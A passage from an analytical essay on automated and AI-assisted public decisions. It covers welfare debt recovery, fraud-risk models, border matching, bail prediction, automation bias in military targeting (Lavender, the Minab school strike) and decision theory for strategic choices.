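The annual income in this example is correct, but it cannot show when she earned the money, just as a count of zero attacks could not show who held a village. The department already had a better record in her fortnightly reports, but overrode it by assuming that everyone works steadily all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady work is especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

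The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned of the legal problem before the scheme began. The Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the prime minister's statement, Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Its head, Catherine Holmes, writes in her preface that she had expected to find out how the government came to adopt such a "patently unreliable" method, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

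One of those failures concerned appeals. People might need payslips several years old to disprove a debt, because the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Some appealed and won, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The government did not challenge those decisions in a higher forum, where a ruling might have settled the question for everyone, so each decision helped only the person who had appealed. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet it ran for three more years.

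A caseworker who averaged incomes by hand would have made the same mistake. Staff had used averaging before 2015, but they usually looked into each case as well. Automation removed most of that work, so one bad assumption affected hundreds of thousands of people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, did use machine learning. From 2013 its risk classification model scored applications between 0 and 1 for how likely they were to be incorrect. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and its features included income and, until 2018, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why a particular family's application had scored high. They could stop the payments while they investigated.

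A high score led only to a check. Most of the damage came afterwards, when the administration often reclaimed the whole year's benefit because parents had missed a signature or could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

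A month earlier, a parliamentary committee had concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021.

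These inquiries do not establish how much of the harm came from the model. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies on suspicion of fraud, and in 2014 they stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one agency, without needing a model to score them. Even a model that found every incorrect application without using nationality would have done great harm, because officials and judges applied the law in a way that turned small errors into ruinous debts.

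### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

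To detect welfare fraud, Amsterdam chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The first version used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city gave journalists the code and ran tests for them on data it could not legally release. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures and the results.

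| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of applicants did the model flag? | 35% | 53% |
| What share of its flags were wrong? | 40% | 33% |
| What share of all applicants did it flag wrongly? | 14% | 18% |
| What share of applicants with nothing to investigate did it flag? | 26% | 44% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the second question and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose to equalise the answers to the third question because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

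Better engineering cannot make all these differences disappear. Let r be the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation, s the share of those that the model flags, and d the share of its flags that are wrong. Correct flags make up s × r of the group, and there are d/(1 − d) wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1 − r who have nothing to investigate gives their chance of being flagged:

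f = s × r/(1 − r) × d/(1 − d)

Suppose a city's model flags 50 per cent of the fraudulent applicants in each of two groups, and 40 per cent of the people it flags in each group are blameless. If 50 per cent of applicants in the first group and 60 per cent in the second are fraudulent, the model flags a third of the blameless applicants in the first group and half of them in the second. To make those two rates equal, the city would have to accept a difference between the groups in either the share of fraudulent applicants flagged or the share of flagged applicants who are blameless.

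In Amsterdam's data, r is about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. But r is based on labels assigned by city employees, and the city admitted that these were open to interpretation. If employees had been more likely to find fault with foreigners, the data would show a difference in r that did not exist.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It then reweighted the training examples so that faulty applications counted for less if they came from people with non-Western nationalities and for more if they came from people with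 Western ones. The model's gap between the two groups almost vanished, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. An enforcement employee then checked the model's label, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. The city wanted to know whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to do so for women than men. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000.

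Lighthouse Reports traces the excess of flags to the training data. More than half of the past investigations in the data had found something, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they screened. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one such pilot in six. A longer trial could have shown whether the reversal was chance, and the project's manager wanted another year.

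The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back was also a decision. The pilot is good evidence that careful design and favourable tests do not guarantee a fair system in use, but weak evidence that the caseworkers are fairer. The council that represents benefit recipients had rejected the project in 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

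### Matching travellers to records

Border agencies often have the more basic problem of establishing whether two records refer to the same person. For *Decisions at the data border*, Hall (2017) interviewed 25 people at a European centre that screens airline passengers before they land. The centre's software compares passport details with watchlists and scores the possible matches. One employee explained that the birth years 2001 and 2011 count as a possible match because only one digit differs. Even matches with a perfect score of 100 were sometimes wrong.

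Some passports give 1 January as the date of birth because nobody recorded the real one. A date of birth usually distinguishes people who share a name and birth year, but not these travellers, so false matches probably affect people from countries with poor birth records more often. On the day of his interview, an employee had dismissed a match for a Mohammed Ali born on 1 January 1990 because he knew that thousands of people had such details. He also reasoned that the man on the watchlist was an Afghan, and that an Afghan would not want to fly to northern Iraq.

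He was probably right about the match, given how common the name and date are. His second reason was a guess about Afghans, and the centre might never find out if it was wrong. Staff told Hall that missing a suspect was a less serious offence than spotting one and mishandling the match. "If we completely don't notice something, then I think we get away with it," one said. Staff used their discretion to correct errors in the data, but they also added assumptions that nobody tested. Hall was not allowed to watch them at work, and interviews cannot show how often they were right.

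The European Union is connecting its border and migration databases and building three more, partly because it fears that authorities are missing information about dangerous people. Claudia Aradau of King's College London and her team followed migrants' data through France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in a project called SECURITY FLOWS. CORDIS's summary of their findings, *Why more data is not the panacea for border security*, reports that authorities often failed to collect or share data, and that the data they shared were not always legible. Some records were on paper, and others were out of date. Officials sometimes fingerprinted a person separately for a national database and for Eurodac, the EU's asylum database.

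These findings can support both the EU's plan and Aradau's criticism of it. Connecting the databases will help police who cannot see a record that another country holds. But it will also spread a misspelt name or an outdated suspicion to more places, and a migrant who gets the record corrected in one place may still have to find it in the others. Aradau wants assemblies of experts and citizens, including people who have been through the system, to assess whether such technology is necessary before states adopt it.

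### Against deciding by prediction

Many of these faults seem fixable, for example by using fortnightly incomes or a higher threshold. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that repairs will not be enough for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. A court uses such a system when it jails a defendant because a model predicts he will reoffend. Robodebt falls outside this class because it followed a hand-written rule. Smart Check arguably does too, because it learned to imitate investigators' judgements about applications people had already made.

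"Against Predictive Optimization" makes seven objections. Four concern problems that also affect other systems: poor proxies, distribution shift, the limits of prediction and people who game the rules. The paper cites a bail tool built on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so it overstates the danger and courts detain too many people. The paper also cites a test in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS risk-assessment tool did.

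Another objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a model correctly gives two students the same high risk of leaving school. One is failing her classes, and the other is about to move to another city. Extra tutoring may keep the first in school but is wasted on the second. To learn whom tutoring helps, the school would have to offer it to some students and not others, then compare the results. This is slower and more expensive than fitting a model to old records.

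The remaining objections are that no adjustment can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness, as Amsterdam found, and that proper appeals are expensive. Someone contesting a score needs to know which data and reasoning produced it, and an official needs time to review the case. Developers sell these systems partly by promising to save that time. Wang and colleagues attribute the Dutch scandal to the lack of a proper appeals process, which fits the parents' experience better than a purely technical explanation would.

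*Against Predictive Optimization* examines eight systems, including COMPAS and a tool that predicts child abuse, and finds at least partial evidence for all seven of its objections in every one. However, the eight were selected for their importance, and the partial evidence sometimes comes from similar systems or from the paper's own analysis. The findings therefore support the paper's main recommendation, that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, better than they would support a ban. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. Amnesty argues that even flawless data would produce discrimination if a system's purpose is to scrutinise people who are already marginalised.

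### What New York's judges missed

The strongest reply is that judges and caseworkers also make predictions, and theirs may be worse. The bail estimate that Lundberg and colleagues cite comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which used records of about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decided whom to release before trial, and by law they were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. The paper's model predicted this from the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record.

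In the paper's simulation, courts that followed the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The paper uses "crime" mainly to mean failing to appear in court, but other categories, including violent crime, also fell. The courts could achieve these gains while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

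Comparing a model's decisions with judges' decisions runs into the selective labels problem, because the records show what defendants did only if a judge released them. Suppose the model would release a man the judge jailed. Other men with the same record may have returned to court, but the judge may have jailed this one because he boasted in the courtroom that he would run. Police records have a similar gap for places that officers never patrol.

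Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 people. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict one releases 80, of whom 15 fail to return, so jailing ten more people prevents three failures. Suppose the model then chooses ten people to jail from the 90 whom the lenient judge released. If six of those ten failed to return, the model would have prevented twice as many failures as the strict judge did by jailing ten more people. The outcomes for all ten are known because the lenient judge released them.

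In the real data, the model also chose better than the stricter judges. This is strong evidence that judges jailed many of the wrong people. But the method can only test policies that jail more people than the lenient judges did. For the headline figures, the researchers also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from how released defendants with similar records did behave. They checked how far the jailed defendants could differ from the released ones before the gains disappeared, but no court had yet followed the model.

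Bail predictions are also unusually easy to test, because a court records whether a defendant turned up, whereas "fraud" in a welfare file is often an investigator's opinion. A welfare agency could get better evidence by investigating applicants at random and having a second investigator judge each case without seeing the first one's conclusion. But if Amsterdam's 3 per cent figure is right, 97 of every 100 people investigated this way would have committed no fraud.

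Even in New York, the model could help decide only whom to jail. Wang and colleagues argue that prediction draws attention away from helping defendants to appear in court. In an experiment published in 2020, Alissa Fishbane and colleagues found that text reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth among New Yorkers with summonses for minor offences. Reminders may work less well for bail defendants, many of whom face more serious charges, but a court can text all of them without predicting who will forget.

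## When officials trust the output

The fourth premise of the argument against datafication is that officials usually accept their systems' outputs and treat them as knowledge. The border employee who dismissed the match for Mohammed Ali was an exception, because he knew not to accept every result on his screen.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or against better evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, distinguish two kinds of mistake it causes. A driver who follows her satnav onto a closed road makes an error of commission, because she acts on bad advice. A night watchman who walks past a broken window because the alarm is silent makes an error of omission.

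Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to follow one's own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

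Making a system more accurate can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000. He will see a mistake about once every 20 working days, and by then he may have stopped looking for one. But accepting the system's recommendation is nearly always correct, so frequent agreement is not by itself evidence of bias.

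### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in an experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some participants learned that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that its testing was still under way. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

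In an experiment with 9,000 participants, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The experiment provides little evidence about experts, though, because only 25 participants answered both of its quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the comparison group. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right and this mistake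 was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77 per cent of practice rounds correct against the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may be sensible. But the gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

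The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful. The paper describes keeping only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and 44 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519. The paper's figure for cadets rests on 516 rounds, so it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

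Both groups changed their answers about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's, which is awkward for critics of AI. The cadets paid more attention to whether the adviser was well tested, and changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was. If officers behave the same way, they may trust any confident adviser and be misled by someone who describes a system as better tested than it is.

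It is uncertain how far the results apply to officers at war. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part, and members of the public had done the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The design could not detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army whose officers are unbiased can cause the same harm if its procedures require them to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

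### Twenty seconds a name

Critics often cite Israel's war in Gaza as an example of such procedures. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in a day. The army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and one called Lavender to search for suspected fighters.

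Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned which features to look for, such as frequent changes of phone, from data on known members. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people, though the number kept changing as commanders changed the cut-off score.

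The officers said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct, and that the army approved Lavender's lists for general use about two weeks into the war. One officer said that he then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women.

If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 mistaken targets. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, which a few officers could manage in a week. Checking each for an hour would take 37,000 hours. But the quick check would miss most kinds of mistake. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. An officer who checks only the target's sex could notice that a militant's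 phone had passed to his wife, but not that it had passed to his brother. An officer with time to read the raw intelligence might have seen the difference.

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, also think that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

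Nobody outside the army can settle this, since the officers are anonymous and the army has not published its records. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination without requiring it to be long. But if commanders knew that a tenth of the names were wrong and went ahead, the case does not support the fourth premise. They would have accepted the resulting deaths rather than mistaken the output for knowledge, and teaching junior officers to be more sceptical of software would have changed little.

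### What the files said about Minab

American planners put the school in Minab on their target list because they believed it belonged to a Revolutionary Guards base. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, puts the death toll from the strike at 157 or more. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's figure of 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 teachers.

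MIDB, the US military's authoritative database of foreign sites, still listed the school as a military facility. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

Plenty of evidence outside the database showed that it was a school. It had its own website, as Livingstone notes, citing Reuters. Satellite images showed a playground and sports markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by The New Indian Express. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to MIDB, so the note never reached the people who chose targets seven years later. The New York Times reported that the images they used were also seven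 years old, but even those should have shown the wall between the school and the base.

AI was first involved when planners used Maven to help rank their targets. Livingstone reports that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, did part of this ranking and drafted legal justifications for strikes. People had classified the school as a military site years before the software ranked it, and nothing published so far shows that the software picked it out by itself.

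The schedule left little time to find the mistake. Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and the military had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. Much of the intelligence on the first targets was over ten years old. According to a CNN report cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), analysts updated the files on mobile and more dangerous targets before those on fixed sites such as this one.

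Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and officials told Bloomberg that confidence in its military status stayed high. But if every reviewer starts from the same database entry, several reviews give little more assurance than one. American doctrine includes an optional further step, target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Los Angeles Times could not establish whether anyone had requested it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who used to run Project Maven, told the paper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

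Central Command once had ten people working to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that left it with one, and nobody on the team reviewed the school before the strike.

### Trusting Maven and ignoring the alerts

Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the Iran school strike, along with flawed intelligence and old images, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If they took the lack of a warning as reassurance, they made an error of omission.

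Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The company and the investigators could both be right if Maven worked as Palantir designed it but some of its users believed it did more. Someone still had to tell those users what Maven did not check, and the published accounts don't establish whose job that was.

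CNN's sources described nearly the opposite problem. The Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts that some records were out of date and needed rechecking. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to two sources, senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". If so, the commanders disregarded correct warnings, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, though haste explains it better than either. The two accounts are compatible, because planners may have relied on Maven while their superiors bypassed alerts from another program. To prevent a repetition, a state has to know which failure mattered more, since training officers to distrust AI would not stop commanders from ignoring its warnings.

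The military seems to have understood the error quickly but had more trouble learning from it. One of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days" how it had happened, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April. But sources told Cohen that the command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders still bombing Iran could have used it. By early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation replaced that stage.

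In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not explained what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which cited The Atlantic. Until it does, the explanation depends mostly on anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own part of the military.

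### A chatbot's guess in the usual format

At Minab, people made the original mistake and software passed it on. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot made the claim about nuclear components. The analyst had the intelligence about the cargo manifest and could have checked the claim against it before having AI write up the claim as a standard report.

The commanders trusted the report's format and apparently did not know that the claim came from a chatbot, so their mistake was not automation bias. American analytic standards require intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain they are and separate evidence from assumptions. A commander who sees a report in the usual format can normally assume that somebody has done this work, but a chatbot can produce the same format without doing it.

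Suppose that 90 per cent of the reports analysts write themselves are right, but only 60 per cent of those they copy from a chatbot without checking. If one report in ten is copied, 87 per cent of all reports will be right. Commanders would hardly notice the drop from 90 per cent. Yet each copied report is four times as likely to be wrong as one an analyst wrote, and commanders cannot tell which reports were copied because they all look alike.

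Labelling every claim that came from a chatbot would help officials judge whether to trust it, provided that analysts applied the labels honestly and somebody then checked the claims. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. The Straits Times quotes one source as saying that the report that nearly led to the boarding was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The danger of war may be exaggerated, since boarding a ship need not lead to one.

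Here the fourth premise holds for the analyst, who seems to have treated a chatbot's guess as a finding. It holds only loosely for the commanders, because an analyst who invented the cargo himself would have misled them just as badly, although a chatbot makes it much easier to report invented cargo by accident.

### Stale files and hurried people

Defenders of AI can blame the Minab strike on old files and people in a hurry. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that the strike was probably "human error in wartime" and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame for feeding outdated data into Maven.

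Outdated records and inadequate checks were enough to cause a deadly targeting error in 1999, without AI. In May of that year, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

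But the software partly caused the hurry at Minab. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. If 1,000 targets must be reviewed in three 12-hour days, a staff of 2,000 can spend 72 hours of work on each target, while a staff of 20 can spend 43 minutes. The American military could have used Maven to prepare fewer targets and examine each more carefully, but it chose to strike more than 1,000 in a day. Without such software, it would probably have had to attempt fewer strikes.

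Defenders also argue, with good reason, that AI could have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. This check should find a school that has its own website. Modern language models could easily do it, since they can search the web, read Persian and describe a satellite image.

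Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that a program flags 4 of them along with 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. Analysts then have 54 targets to examine. At two hours each, this takes 108 hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list, but the analysts will miss the one wrong target that the program didn't flag.

An alert about the age of a file is much cruder. When most files are old, it goes off for most targets and doesn't help a commander decide which ones to remove. This may be partly why commanders set the alerts aside. They would find a list of 54 suspicious targets easier to act on, but 50 of those would be false alarms, and a commander who ignores warnings to save time could ignore these too. Better software would have helped at Minab only if someone had been willing to delay a strike because of what it found.

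The same remedy might have worked for the Chinese ship. A second model could have compared the draft report with the manifest, although it might have repeated the error if it had the same weaknesses. The remedy fits the officers' account of Gaza less well, because they said the army had already measured how often Lavender was wrong.

Evidence that AI has made strikes safer in practice is harder to find. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found none in the early American experiments with AI in Somalia, where harm to civilians increased after its introduction. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase, and the experiments used much weaker software than Maven has now. The experiments are a reason to ask for measurements before accepting that newer systems reduce harm, but they don't show that newer systems can't do so.

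### Maven checks its own targets

Central Command has since adopted much of what the defenders propose. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets, and has stricter procedures for updating the files on planned targets before it authorises a strike. Before Minab, some personnel believed Maven was already making checks of this kind.

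Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a school and planners remove the building from their list, the old database entry will remain until a person changes it. Another command that uses the same database may then put the building back on a list. The analyst's discovery in 2019 had no effect for much the same reason.

The new checks may also make errors of omission more likely. The absence of a warning from Maven used to mean very little, but now it suggests that the software has checked for problems and found none. Analysts with hundreds of targets to review may therefore spend less time on those without a flag.

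Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 targets, careful human review would catch three of the five wrong ones, and that every flag from the program leads to a correct decision. If analysts still review the whole list, and their misses are unrelated to the program's, about 8 per cent of wrong targets will get through. If they become complacent and review only the flagged targets, 20 per cent will. Careful review without the program would miss 40 per cent, so the program would help even complacent analysts do better than that. But this depends on how accurate the program is in the places where the military uses it. If it caught only two of the five in a country where few schools have websites, complacent analysts would miss 60 per cent of the wrong targets, and the military would do better with careful review alone.

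## Prediction and judgement in strategic decisions

An army with a flawless target list would still have to decide whether to attack. Forecasts help with that decision, and AI systems now forecast many events about as well as skilled people, but a government needs more than a forecast to decide.

Decision theory separates the ingredients. Let a be an action the government could take and s a state the world might be in. Then p(s|a) is the probability of that state if the government takes that action, and the utility u(a,s) is a score for how good or bad the result would be. The government should choose the action with the highest value of

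Σₛ p(s|a) × u(a,s)

where Σₛ means adding up over all the states. Data can improve p. Someone also has to supply the scores, the list of actions and the list of states.

### An explosion on a frigate

Suppose an explosion sinks a country's frigate in disputed waters. A neighbour may have attacked it, or the ship's own ammunition may have blown up by accident. The government considers striking the neighbour's naval base or doing nothing, and the foreign minister scores the four possible combinations of cause and response.

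| Action | The neighbour attacked | It was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the naval base | −10 | −100 |
| Do nothing | −50 | 0 |

Analysts put the chance of an attack at 60 per cent. Striking then has an expected score of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−100), or −46, while doing nothing scores 0.6 × (−50), or −30. The foreign minister therefore wants to do nothing, and would change her mind only if the chance rose above 71 per cent. The defence minister accepts the forecast but thinks an unanswered attack would invite many more, so he scores it at −150. Doing nothing then has an expected score of −90 for him, so he wants to strike, and would do so at any chance above 42 per cent.

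A better forecast will end their disagreement only if it moves the probability below 42 or above 71 per cent. Conclusive evidence would do that, which is a good reason to want more data, but when an attack is ambiguous, such evidence may arrive late or not at all.

Now an official suggests moving the other ships out of reach and investigating. Both ministers score this option at −20 if the neighbour attacked and −5 if it didn't, which gives an expected score of −14. Both prefer it to striking or doing nothing, although nobody has learned anything new about the explosion.

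Omitting a possible state of the world can do as much harm as omitting an action. Suppose half of the 60 per cent probability assigned to the neighbour's guilt should go to an armed group that laid a mine to make the two countries fight. Divers then find traces of a mine, which rules out an accident. An analyst who listed only two states, an accident and the neighbour's guilt, will conclude that the neighbour is certainly guilty, and a strike will have the best score, −10. An analyst who also listed the armed group will put the neighbour's guilt at 50 per cent. If striking an innocent neighbour scores −100 whoever sank the ship, a strike then scores −55.

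Software can help with both lists. A language model asked about the frigate would probably suggest an investigation and mention third parties, since both are common in histories of war. It could also estimate utilities from a government's past decisions. But those estimates would reflect what earlier ministers valued in other circumstances, and current ministers would have to decide whether they shared those values.

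### Cheap forecasts and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, base their account of military AI on a similar division. Georgia Tech's summary lists four components: data, prediction, judgement (working out how to act in line with one's goals and values) and action. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it usually become more valuable, as cheap flights raise demand for hotel rooms. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect good data and clear judgement to become more valuable.

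In their earlier Brookings paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful. A spare-parts depot might qualify, because it has years of records of what broke and everyone agrees that the lorries should run. The sinking of the frigate does not, because it has few precedents and the ministers want different things. They think most military problems are more like the sinking, and they expect even junior soldiers to need a grasp of local politics to guide the machines.

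Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to respond by changing the problem. If an army learns to predict where insurgents will plant bombs, the insurgents might stop planting bombs and start bribing mayors. An enemy can also manipulate the people whose judgement guides the machines, as Hamas did when it let Israeli officers believe it wanted calm. They therefore predict long, confused wars instead of quick robotic ones.

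They argue that human judgement becomes more valuable, but an army may respond to a shortage of judgement by using less of it. When Maven let a small staff do the work of a much larger one, each officer's decisions became more important, but each target could get less human attention. They also treat AI only as a source of prediction, which was reasonable in 2022. A language model that drafts options and weighs aims against each other could replace some human judgement as well as increase the demand for it. How much it replaces will depend on how good its suggestions are.

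### The odds of winning

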